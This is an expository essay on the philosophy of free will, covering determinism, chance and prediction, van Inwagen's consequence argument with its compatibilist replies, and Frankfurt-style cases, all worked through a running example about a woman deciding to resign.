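# Free will under determinism and chance: intentions as causes of action, and the role of prediction

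## What do determinism, chance, prediction and free will mean?

Free will is a kind of control over one's own choices and actions, the kind people have in mind when they say that a choice was up to them. Most people feel sure that they have it, but it is hard to see how they could. Choices are events, and earlier events seem to lead up to them. If those earlier events fix what a person will choose, it is unclear what remains for the person to control. Chance does not obviously help, because nobody controls chance either. Philosophers have worked on the problem since Plato and Aristotle, and they still disagree about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* opens with David Hume's eighteenth-century description of it as "the most contentious question of metaphysics".

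The problem of free will also includes two narrower questions. One is whether a deliberate intention causes the action that follows it or merely comes before it. The other is what it means for freedom if the person choosing, or someone else, knows the choice beforehand.

Suppose Ana spends a week wondering whether to leave her job. On Sunday she decides to resign on Friday. On Monday a friend who knows her well writes down a prediction that she will resign, and on Friday she hands in the letter. Her case raises three hard questions about free will. Did the state of the world a year earlier already determine what she would do? Did her decision on Sunday cause her to hand in the letter on Friday? Does her friend's correct prediction count against her having acted freely?

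### Decision, intention and action

A decision is an event in which a person who has been unsure what to do settles the matter. An intention is a commitment to doing something, and it lasts until the person acts, forgets or changes her mind. Ana decides on Sunday, and the resulting intention lasts until Friday. Philosophers call an intention to do something later a distal intention, and an intention to do something now a proximal one. Ana has a distal intention all week, and a proximal one when she stands at her manager's desk and holds out the letter. Some intentions don't need a decision. A man who unlocks his front door every evening intends to unlock it, though he was never in doubt about whether to do so.

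An action is something a person does rather than something that happens to her. Handing over the letter is an action, but tripping on the carpet on the way to the desk is not.

A person can be free to choose without being free to act, and the reverse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Allison, who wakes from a nap and decides to walk her dog, unaware that a blizzard has piled snow against her front door. She chooses freely but is not free to carry out her choice. If the door were clear but someone had brainwashed her during the nap into wanting the walk, she could go, but the walk would hardly be free. Free will therefore concerns mainly the choice, and only secondarily the movement.

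### Determinism and chance

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It has a simple mathematical form. Let S(t) stand for the complete physical state of the world at time t. If determinism is true, the laws supply a function F such that, for any time t₀ and any later time t,

S(t) = F(S(t₀), t₀, t).

Determinism can be defined using a function, which gives exactly one output for each input. If the input is the state of the world a year before Ana's resignation, the output is a single state for that Friday, with Ana at the desk. Bertrand Russell defined a deterministic system in much the same way, and *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) prefers his definition to its rivals because it matches present mathematical usage. *Laws of Physics* (2023) instead compares possible worlds, and counts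 a world as deterministic if any two worlds that its laws allow agree at all times whenever they agree at one time. So if our world is deterministic, and a second world with the same laws was exactly like it last New Year's Day, the Ana in that world would resign on Friday too.

Determinism must be defined in terms of the state of the whole world, because the state of one part may not be enough to fix what happens there later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and stays outside a little longer to enjoy it. A month earlier, the light she saw had not yet reached the solar system, so even a complete description of the solar system at that time would not have been enough to determine what she did.

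The definition of determinism also doesn't use the word "cause". Everyday causes are looser than laws. A football game on television and a slight thirst may cause a man to go to the fridge for a beer, but not if the phone rings with bad news first. Such causes are also less alarming, since they look like his reasons for going. Determinism is more alarming because under it the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that he goes.

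Under determinism, Ana's resignation follows from the past and the laws of nature. It is still not inevitable in every sense, because with a different past the laws might have led to a different outcome. Only a much stronger thesis, which *Laws of Physics* calls strong determinism, would rule that out, because it says the laws permit exactly one possible world. Deterministic laws in physics also tend to work in both directions in time, so the present state fixes the past just as it fixes the future. A few philosophers have used this symmetry to defend free will.

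Specialists still dispute the exact definition of determinism. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025), in *Deterministic Theories*, complain that nobody has made clear what it takes for two worlds to "agree", and they prefer to treat determinism as a property of scientific theories rather than of the world. The rough definition has mostly been enough for the debate about free will.

Indeterminism, the denial of determinism, holds that at some times the past and the laws leave more than one future possible. The everyday word for this is "chance". Indeterministic laws are usually pictured as probabilistic. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* explains that under such laws even a perfectly known state yields only a probability distribution for later states. Suppose that the state of the world on Saturday night gave Ana a 90 per cent probability of deciding to resign on Sunday and a 10 per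 cent probability of deciding to stay. Then either decision was possible, and nothing in the past or the laws determined which she made. A world would also be indeterministic if its laws were strict but did not cover everything in it.

Determinism is false if there is any chance at all, however little and wherever it occurs. If a particle appeared by chance once every thousand years and everything else were determined, determinism would be false, but Ana would have no reason to feel any freer. Philosophers use the name "near determinism" for a more realistic case, in which chance operates among the smallest particles while large objects, including people, behave as if determinism were true.

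### Predictability and fate

In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could analyse all of it. Such an intelligence would know the future as well as the past. Determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability concerns what somebody can measure and compute. Laplace's famous image of determinism has led people to confuse the two, and the philosopher Karl Popper even defined determinism in terms of predictability.

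Chaotic systems are the standard example of systems that are deterministic but unpredictable. Suppose a ball rolls without friction on a billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. Under Newton's laws, its starting position and direction determine its whole path. But any small difference in direction grows each time the ball hits the obstacle, so two shots that start almost identically soon end up far apart.

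Small differences can grow quickly even under a deterministic rule. One such rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops whatever stands before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.2, the result after twelve steps is 0.2 again, but starting from 0.2001, it is 0.6096. The gap doubles at every step, so predicting another twelve steps ahead with the same accuracy requires knowing the starting number about four thousand times more precisely.

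Radium is the opposite case. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, a complete description of a radium atom does not determine when it will decay, only the probability that it will decay in a given period. Yet physicists can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radium will decay in a given time, because the random variations among its atoms average out. If each of N atoms has an even chance of decaying within a certain period, the expected number of decays is N/2 and the typical deviation from it is √N/2. For a hundred atoms, that means 50 decays, give or take 5. For 10²⁰ atoms, which weigh less than a twentieth of a gram, the typical deviation is one ten-billionth of the expected number.

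So the note that Ana's friend writes on Monday is poor evidence for determinism. The friend could be right nearly every time about a person whose choices contained some chance, and could be hopeless about a person in a deterministic world who was hard to read. (A predictor who is part of the world in question faces some further limits, even with perfect information.)

Fatalism is the thesis that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. If Ana had been fated to resign on Friday, she would have resigned then even if she had decided on Sunday to stay. Determinism does not imply this. In a deterministic world, Ana resigns because she thought about it for a week and decided to, and her thinking is one of the steps by which the past leads to her resignation. If she had decided otherwise, she would have stayed. Whether that is enough for freedom is a real question, but it is separate from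 whether her thinking makes a difference.

### What physics leaves open

Quantum mechanics has not refuted determinism, at least not yet, though people often say it has. The theory's central law, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic. Chance enters if one adds that the equation sometimes gives way to a "collapse", in which a system spread over several possibilities jumps at random to one of them. The many-worlds interpretation is a version without collapse, in which all the outcomes occur in different branches of reality and the whole develops deterministically. David Bohm's 1952 theory is also deterministic. In it, particles always have definite positions, and a second equation governs their motion. The theory makes the same predictions as the standard one for the phenomena that both cover, but nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to the full range of modern particle physics.

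Philosophers disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, 17 per cent of those who answered the question favoured collapse, 19 per cent many worlds and 22 per cent hidden variables, the family that includes Bohm's theory (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Most of the rest chose "other".

Even Newtonian physics is not as clearly deterministic as Laplace supposed. John Norton described a ball resting at the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever, or to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, with nothing to set it off. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Observation may not settle whether the world is deterministic, since a chaotic deterministic process can look very much like a random one.

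The central question about free will is therefore whether anyone could be free if determinism were true. People can debate this before physicists settle whether determinism is true.

### Two senses of free will

When people say that a choice was up to Ana, they may mean that she had the ability to do otherwise, so that when she decided on Sunday to resign, she could have decided to stay. Or they may mean that she was the source of the decision, in the way that makes a choice one's own. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, illustrates both senses with the trip to work. In the first sense, he freely chooses to drive only if he could also have freely chosen to cycle or to skip work. In the second, he freely chooses to drive only if the choice does not ultimately derive from anything outside him.

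The modern debate has focused mainly on the ability to do otherwise. But knowing that Ana could have stayed does not explain why she resigned, and a decision that might have gone either way could still have come from something other than her own judgement. Philosophers are therefore also interested in sourcehood, the idea that a person must be the source of her choice, though they disagree about how much it requires. Timpe's wording is strict, but on a weaker reading, the choice need only come from the person's own reasoning or from motives she identifies with, whatever earlier causes those may have. Many philosophers think that free will requires both sourcehood and some ability to do otherwise. Neither idea settles whether determinism threatens free will, and each has defenders on both sides of that question.

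Much of the interest in free will comes from its link with moral responsibility. A branch that falls on a car is responsible for the broken window only in the sense that it caused the damage, but people also blame one another for what they do. Suppose Ana had promised her colleagues to see a difficult project through to the summer. If she broke the promise by leaving, she might deserve blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, and not because blaming her would deter others or improve her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) treats deserving blame in this sense as central to the issue. It seems unfair to blame Ana in that way unless leaving was up to her.

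Some philosophers therefore define free will as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. This definition is useful because it lets us test a theory of free will by whether it implies sensible judgments about who deserves blame. It does not suit John Martin Fischer, who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that determinism would rule out free will but not moral responsibility, because responsibility requires a weaker kind of control.

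### The main positions

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Compatibilists need not believe in determinism, and David Lewis, a prominent compatibilist, thought it false. Incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out free will. The best-known argument for it is that, under determinism, every action follows from the distant past and the laws of nature, and nobody has any choice about those. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political view) combines incompatibilism with the claim that people do have free will, which implies that determinism is false. Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will that moral responsibility requires. Sceptics need not believe in determinism either, because they can argue that chance would take away control just as much.

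The PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers to choose among compatibilism, libertarianism and "no free will". The organisers invited 7,685 people, of whom 1,785 completed the survey and 1,758 answered this question. *Free will*, the survey's page on the question, also compares the answers with those from a similar 2009 poll, using comparable departments. The figures are percentages of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each view.

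| View | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Libertarianism | 18.8 | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| No free will | 11.2 | 12.2 | 10.0 |

About 4.5 per cent of respondents in 2020 called themselves agnostic or undecided. Compatibilism's lead is large and, at the comparable departments, slightly larger than before. But fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and about 1,430 of the 1,785 who did placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities. The survey's labels also leave out some distinctions. Strictly, compatibilism is only the claim that determinism would allow free will, so a person could accept it while doubting that anyone is in fact free. And a philosopher who agreed with Fischer might tick "no free will" and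 still think that Ana, if she broke her promise, deserved the blame.

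## Could anyone act otherwise if determinism is true?

When Ana decided on Sunday to resign, it seemed to her that she could also have decided to stay. Incompatibilists argue that she could not have if determinism is true, because her decision followed from the distant past and the laws of nature, and nobody has any choice about those. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen first published his version of this argument, called the consequence argument, in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and developed it in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*.

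### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen gave three formal versions, and philosophers have mostly discussed the third. In it, "Np" is short for "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", and an arrow means "if … then". The argument uses two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np. (Nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary.)
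- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Van Inwagen illustrated Beta with an exploding sun. Suppose the sun will explode in a certain year and nobody has a choice about that. Suppose also that nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends that year if the sun explodes. Then nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends that year.

Now let H be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and R the statement that Ana resigns on Friday. If determinism is true, the argument runs as follows:

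1. □((H & L) → R), by the definition of determinism.
2. □(H → (L → R)), from 1, by ordinary logic.
3. N(H → (L → R)), from 2, by Alpha.
4. NH, a premise: the past is fixed.
5. N(L → R), from 3 and 4, by Beta.
6. NL, a premise: the laws are fixed.
7. NR, from 5 and 6, by Beta.

So nobody, including Ana, ever had a choice about whether she would resign. The argument doesn't depend on R being about Ana, so the same steps work for anything that anyone ever does.

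The two premises are only that nobody can do anything about the past or the laws of nature. They don't imply that either is logically necessary. The universe might have started differently or had different laws.

The argument also avoids a mistake that fatalists often make. A fatalist might reason that necessarily, if Ana is going to resign, she is going to resign; that she is going to resign; and that she is therefore going to resign necessarily. This doesn't follow, because only the "if" statement is necessary. It would follow if her resigning were also necessary, but that is what the fatalist is trying to prove. In the consequence argument, N applies both to the past and to the link between the past and Ana's act. Whether it follows that N applies to the act depends on Beta.

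### The coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is unreliable. Suppose a fair coin lies on a table all day and nobody tosses it, though Sally could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true, since the coin does not land at all. Nobody had a choice about p, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and nobody had a choice about q for the same reason. But Sally did have a choice about whether p and q were both true. If she had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails, and one of them would have been false.

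Alpha and Beta together imply that she had no such choice. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about the logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. Applying Beta to this and Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q). Since Alpha looks safe, Beta seems to be at fault, and van Inwagen conceded in 2000 that it is invalid. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (Merlussi 2022) argues that he need not have conceded this. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of "what if" statements, there is a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed. If it would have landed heads, Sally could have done something that would have made p false, and if tails, something that would have made q false. On this view she had a choice about one of them, so the example does not show that Beta is invalid.

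Most philosophers have preferred to repair the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes two repairs. Van Inwagen redefined Np to mean that p is true and would still have been true if anyone had done anything else they were able to do. The coin is then no longer a counterexample, because Sally could have tossed it, and it might have landed heads. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept the old N and replaced Beta with a stricter rule: from Np and □(p → q), infer Nq. The argument then becomes very short. Nobody has a choice about H and L taken together, and together they entail R, so nobody has a choice about R. The coin is not a counterexample to this rule either, because "the coin does not land heads" does not entail that it lands neither heads nor tails.

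The repairs require stronger premises. The short version has to assume that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, since the coin example shows that this doesn't follow from having no choice about each. This assumption is still very plausible. With van Inwagen's new N, the argument has to assume that nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, the laws might have been different, and some compatibilists deny this.

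### "If she had chosen to"

The oldest compatibilist reply, which goes back to Hume, concerns the meaning of "can". On the conditional analysis, Ana could have stayed if and only if she would have stayed had she chosen to. This can be true under determinism, and it is true of Ana, since nothing was forcing her out of her job. The analysis also explains why she has no control over the past or the laws of nature, since she would not change either however hard she tried. If the analysis is right, the consequence argument has true premises and a false conclusion, so Beta is invalid for a second reason.

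Compulsions and phobias are the main difficulty. The philosopher Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, describes a person with an obsession so deep that she is psychologically incapable of even trying to do anything else. It may still be true that she would succeed if she tried, but because she can't try, most people would say that she is not able to do otherwise. Similarly, a man who is frozen by a terror of deep water while a child drowns may be a strong swimmer. It may be true that he would have saved the child if he had chosen to, but he could not choose to.

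The simple analysis also fails in the other direction, because it implies that people lack some abilities they have. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, discuss examples from David Lewis. A stammerer may be able to say "hello" as long as he doesn't try, because trying brings on the stammer. A fine footballer who tries to score and narrowly misses was still able to score. Beebee and colleagues report that philosophers now universally reject the simple analysis.

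A compatibilist might answer that Ana has no phobia. But the examples show that "she would have if she had chosen to" is not enough for "she could have". We also need to know whether she could have chosen to, which was the original question. If "she could have chosen to stay" only means "she would have chosen to stay if she had chosen to choose it", we then have to ask whether she could have chosen to choose it.

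### Abilities as dispositions

Kadri Vihvelin and several other philosophers have tried to do better by treating abilities as dispositions. A sugar cube in the bowl is soluble, and it would be soluble even if determinism were true and the laws and the past guaranteed that it would never get wet. Dispositions don't go away when nothing triggers them. On Vihvelin's account, free will is a bundle of dispositions, including those to think about reasons and to choose and act in light of them. Ana had them all on Sunday, so she was able to decide to stay, in much the same sense that the dry cube is able to dissolve.

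This account handles some of the cases that defeat the simple analysis. The man by the water lacks one of the dispositions in the bundle, because his fear stops him from responding to reasons for going in. The stammerer has the disposition to speak, but trying to speak interferes with it, much as packing a glass in foam keeps it from breaking without making it less fragile.

The objection is that a person can keep a disposition and still be unable to use it when it matters. List gives the example of a pianist who usually plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She has the general ability to play it, but it doesn't follow that she could have played it then, which is what we would want to know before blaming her. Nothing like stage fright was holding Ana back, but an incompatibilist will say that the past and the laws of nature prevented her from acting otherwise just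 as effectively, though less visibly.

List points out that it would be unfair to dismiss a theory of ability merely because it makes ability compatible with determinism, since that would settle the dispute by definition. But although the dispositional theory explains well what makes a creature capable of choice, it is weaker at explaining what that creature can do on a particular occasion.

### Breaking the laws

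David Lewis attacked the argument in a different way in his 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". Van Inwagen called it "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism", and the reviewer of *Thinking about Free Will* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* agreed.

Lewis restated the consequence argument as an attempt to show that compatibilism leads to absurdity. Suppose determinism is true and Ana resigned but was able to stay. The actual past and laws entail that she resigns, so if she had stayed, either the past or the laws would have been different. It seems to follow that she was able to change the past or break a law of nature. Nobody can do either, so she was not able to stay.

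Lewis replied that "able to break a law" has two meanings:

- Ana was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.
- Ana was able to do something that would itself have broken a law, or would have caused a law to be broken.

The second would be a superpower, like the ability to run faster than light. The compatibilist is committed only to the first. On Lewis's theory, if Ana had decided to stay, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before her decision. Then some tiny event that the actual laws forbid would have happened, perhaps in her brain. Lewis called it a divergence miracle. Everything after it, up to her decision to stay, would have followed the laws. Ana would not have performed or caused the miracle, because it would have come before her decision. It is a miracle only by the standards of the actual laws. If it had happened, the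 laws would have been slightly different and nothing would have violated them.

Some compatibilists keep the laws the same, so they have to accept that if Ana had decided to stay, the past would have been at least a little different all the way back to the Big Bang. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, call this group "multiple pasts" compatibilists and Lewis's followers "local miracle" compatibilists. Neither group thinks Ana could have altered the past. Her staying would not have caused the earlier differences.

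This suggests another way to understand why the past seems fixed and the future open. Perhaps the past is fixed only in the sense that causes come before their effects, so nothing we do now affects it. The future is open in the sense that it depends on what we choose. Both are true in a deterministic world.

Van Inwagen replied in 2004 that Lewis still has to credit ordinary people with the ability to perform miracles. Many people have a simpler objection, that the past and the laws limit what a person can do, so she can't do anything that would require either to have been different. If that is right, Lewis's distinction doesn't help Ana. Lewis's defenders answer that everybody's abilities depend on things outside their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis is right that compatibilism doesn't lead to absurdity, but that the ability he attributes to us is still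 hard to believe in.

In the 1981 paper, Lewis assumed that people in a deterministic world could have acted otherwise, and showed that this assumption is less strange than it looks. I think the paper doesn't argue that Ana could have stayed. Lewis began to fill that gap in the autumn of 2000 by outlining a paper on ability, but he died before writing it.

On that outline, as Beebee and colleagues reconstruct it, a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is something that would stop her and "would not go away if things were just a little different". Paralysis and locked doors are obstacles. The exact state of Ana's brain just before she decided led to her resigning, but it may not have been an obstacle to her staying. If a very slightly different state would have led her to stay, it doesn't meet the second condition. An incompatibilist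 will ask why it matters what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, since Ana wasn't in them.

The outline also gives a short argument for compatibilism. We know that we often have a choice about what to do, and we know it better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. We don't know whether determinism is true. So, for all we know, we have choices in a deterministic world, and Lewis inferred that this must really be possible. The inference is the doubtful step. If the consequence argument is sound, anyone who doesn't know whether determinism is true doesn't know whether she has choices either.

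### Laws that only describe

The premise that the laws are fixed is most convincing if laws govern events, so that they are in force before anything happens and make it happen as it does. Philosophers who follow Hume reject this picture. On their view, the laws are a summary of everything that ever happens, and nothing in nature enforces them. In Lewis's version, the laws are the regularities in the summary that best combines simplicity with information.

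If that is right, the laws are what they are partly because of what people do. Ana's resignation is one of the countless events that the laws summarise. They entail that she resigns, given the past, in something like the way that a complete and accurate record of a football season entails the result of each match. The record doesn't make anybody win. If Ana had stayed, the best summary of the world would have been slightly different, and a Humean can say this without giving her any strange power over nature. (Some philosophers also use the Humean view to explain how a prediction can fail when the person it concerns hears of it.)

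But this may give people too much power. If laws are only summaries, it is not obvious why Ana can't run faster than light, since the summary would just have been different if she had. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that free action in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But she thinks Lewis's own view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we have that ability, and she counts this as a reason to reject his position. She proposes a broadly conditional account of ability instead. Ana can't outrun light because she would fail however hard she tried, but she could have stayed because she would have if she had chosen to. This brings back the kind of account that incompatibilists reject.

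The Humean view also doesn't challenge the other premise. Whatever laws are, the state of the world before there were people doesn't depend on what Ana does. Many philosophers also doubt the view for reasons unrelated to free will. If nothing enforces the regularities in nature, it seems an extraordinary coincidence that there are any.

### Alternatives at the level of psychology

List accepts more of the incompatibilist's case than most compatibilists do. He agrees that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and that this means a real possibility of doing otherwise, not just a conditional or a disposition. He also agrees that under determinism only one future is physically possible. But he denies that only one course of action is then possible for the agent.

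His reason is that psychology and physics describe the world at different levels. A psychological description of Ana mentions her beliefs, her wishes and her circumstances, but not the position of every particle in her brain. Many physical states could therefore realise the same psychological state, although any psychological difference requires a physical one.

Suppose, as a toy model, that there are only two moments, noon and one o'clock on Sunday, and only two physically possible histories of the world.

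| Possible history | Physical state at noon | Psychological state at noon | Physical state at one | Psychological state at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | a₁ | Undecided | b₁ | Decided to resign |
| Alternative | a₂ | Undecided | b₂ | Decided to stay |

The model is deterministic at the physical level, since a₁ always leads to b₁ and a₂ always leads to b₂. But a₁ and a₂ realise the same psychological state, so Ana has the same beliefs, wishes and doubts in both. At the psychological level, that state can lead to either decision.

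List states this precisely. A history h assigns a state h(t) to each time t. A set of possible histories is deterministic if any two that agree up to some time agree at all times. In the model, the two physical histories never agree, because a₁ and a₂ are different, so they form a deterministic set. Let σ be the function that takes each physical state to the psychological state it realises. Since σ(a₁) = σ(a₂), the two psychological histories agree at noon and then diverge, so they do not form a deterministic set.

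The model proves only that several actions can be possible for a person at the psychological level even if the physical level is deterministic. List needs a further argument that the psychological level is the right one for questions about what people can do. Part of his argument is that our best theories of human behaviour, such as decision theory, explain people's choices in terms of the options they have. Adding or removing an option can change what people choose, even if they would never have chosen that option. List thinks we should believe in whatever our best theories in a field require, and so we should believe in these options just as we believe in electrons.

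He also appeals to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's work on the word "can". People always use it relative to some set of facts, often unstated. A traveller can fly from London to Paris given the transport available, but not given her bank balance. Kratzer imagined a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher who objects that, given the whole situation, he obviously could not. The philosopher misunderstands the judge, who wants to know what the man could have done given certain aspects of the situation. On List's reading, these aspects are the man's capacities as an agent.

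List's account handles compulsion better than the conditional analysis does, because it implies that a person has no alternative if her obsession leaves only one action psychologically possible for her. List accepts that people would not have free will in his sense if psychologists found deterministic psychological laws, so that people's psychological states fixed their choices. He thinks this unlikely, because upbringing, genes and social background have only ever explained part of the differences in how people behave.

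### Is it only ignorance?

One objection is that Ana seems to have alternatives only to somebody who doesn't know the physical state of the world. At noon the world was in state a₁, not a₂, and a₁ leads only to her resignation. Cyr and Gilley compare her to someone playing a simple video game. Two different strings of code could have produced the scene on the screen, and each would lead to a different next scene. The player thinks she can bring about either scene. But only one string is running, and if she found out which, she would conclude she had never had a real alternative. In their view, the openness at the psychological level is only "an epistemic limitation on our part".

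The openness in List's model isn't quite ignorance, because it doesn't depend on what anybody knows. An observer who knew all of physics and knew that the world was in state a₁ would still agree that Ana's psychological state was compatible with either decision. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, distinguishes what is possible given a system's detailed micro-state from what is possible given its coarser macro-state. The two sets of possibilities differ, and both are objective.

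But the objection can be made without the word. Ana's psychological state left both decisions open, though it was only part of her situation. For her to stay, the world would have had to be in a₂ at noon and, given the laws, to have had a different past. Cyr and Gilley therefore argue that List, like any other compatibilist, has given up the fixed past or the fixed laws, and has not explained why we may do so. List has replied that the consequence argument confuses two levels, because it concerns whether agents have a choice about facts of physics. Cyr and Gilley answer that people often have a choice about such facts. For example, somebody who presses a button at a particle collider may have a choice about whether there is an electron in it.

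Gebharter (2019) makes the same point in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, using a probabilistic model built from assumptions that List shares. In this model, physical determinism makes doing otherwise impossible at the psychological level too. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* likewise argues that physical details can affect what is possible for an agent.

The remaining disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed when we ask what Ana could have done. Lewis observed that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, because he had the right kind of larynx and brain. But given that he had never learned Finnish, he could not speak it, and nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. Incompatibilists hold fixed every fact about the past and the laws of nature, and given those facts Ana could only have resigned. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, argues that compatibilists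 can defend holding fewer facts fixed without relying on List's special level for agents, and that the kind of possibility they have in mind need not be inferior. Each side needs a reason for its view on whether freedom requires an alternative that is possible given the whole past and the laws. Some compatibilists avoid the dispute by accepting that Ana could not have stayed and denying that her freedom depended on being able to.

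## Can an action be free if no alternative was open?

Until the late 1960s, both sides in the free-will debate usually assumed that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false. If he was right, compatibilists can hold Ana responsible for resigning without showing that she could have stayed. And if free will is the control that responsibility requires, she may also have resigned of her own free will.

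### Frankfurt's case

Whatever makes an act unavoidable usually also causes it. A man under hypnosis can't help doing what he does, and he does it because of the hypnosis. Frankfurt noticed that something can make an act unavoidable without causing it. Suppose Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones is reasonable, so the threat would have been enough to make him do it. But fear plays no part, and he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thought Jones was as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

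One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. So Frankfurt changed the story. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide otherwise, he will make Jones decide and act as Black wishes, by hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Readers who think Jones could still escape these methods may imagine a stronger one. But Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

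The same could be true of Ana. Suppose a rival who wants her job has secretly put a device in her brain that will make her decide to resign if she is about to decide on Sunday to stay. She weighs her reasons and decides to resign, so the device never activates. She could not have decided to stay, but everything would have happened the same way without the device. If she broke a promise to her colleagues by leaving, it is therefore hard to see why she would deserve any less blame than if the device had never been there.

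John Locke told a similar story in the seventeenth century, about a man who wakes in a locked room with company he enjoys and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains why this is a weaker example. The man could not have left, but he could have decided to try, and we probably hold him responsible for his decision to stay. Ana lacks even that alternative, because the device in her brain would control the decision itself.

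Frankfurt proposed instead that a person is not responsible for what she did if she did it only because she could not have done otherwise. This principle still excuses the man under hypnosis, but not Ana, who had her own reasons for resigning.

### Why the device has to predict

The device must step in before Ana decides to stay, so it needs some sign of what she is about to decide. In a footnote to his own example, Frankfurt suggested that Black might know that Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other.

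Two libertarians, Robert Kane in 1985 and David Widerker in 1995, based an objection on the sign that triggers the device. Suppose Ana always frowns just before deciding to stay somewhere and never before deciding to leave. On Sunday she doesn't frown, so the device does nothing. If the missing frown guarantees that she will decide to resign, something had already settled her decision before she made it, and a libertarian will not agree that she was responsible for it. If it doesn't, she could still have decided to stay after the point when the device would have acted, so she had an alternative after all.

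Frankfurt pointed out that his example doesn't assume determinism. The twitch may guarantee the choice even if nothing earlier guaranteed the twitch. But this doesn't help much, because a libertarian can object to any choice that an earlier brain state settles, however that state came about.

John Martin Fischer has replied that even if the sign guarantees Ana's decision, the device can't be what excuses her, since it never did anything. If she isn't responsible, it must be for some other reason. This is a fair point about the device, but the libertarian can answer that she isn't responsible because whatever guaranteed her decision also produced it.

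Other philosophers have tried to build a case in which nothing guarantees the decision in advance. In an example by Derk Pereboom, Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason came to mind, and even then he might go ahead. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would sense such a reason and make him choose to evade the tax. No such reason occurs to him, and he chooses to evade the tax on his own. The reason could have come to him at any moment before he decided, so the decision was never settled in advance. But he could not have decided to pay, because the device would have stopped him.

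This example is cleverer than the frown, though it may not satisfy a strict libertarian. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* distinguishes two meanings of "undetermined". A decision may be undetermined at each earlier moment, or undetermined by all the earlier moments taken together. Kane's argument defeats only examples in which the decision is undetermined in both ways. Joe's decision seems to be undetermined only at each moment, because once the whole period has passed without a moral reason, evading the tax is his only option left.

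Alfred Mele and David Robb removed the sign altogether, so their version needs no prediction. In it, a process in the agent's brain will produce the decision at a set time unless he makes the same decision on his own at that moment. But the process must also disable every other decision, and critics say that this is hard to distinguish from determining the one that is left. In *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* (2014), Lockie argues against two of Pereboom's examples and one by Widerker, who had come to construct such a case himself.

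Defenders of the principle have also looked for small alternatives that the device leaves open. Ana could at least have frowned, or have failed to decide to resign *on her own*. Fischer calls these "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. If she had frowned, the device would have taken over, and it is odd to suppose that she is responsible for her decision because the device might have made it for her. Widerker argues more directly that if her colleagues blame her, she can ask what they would have had her do, and they have no good answer.

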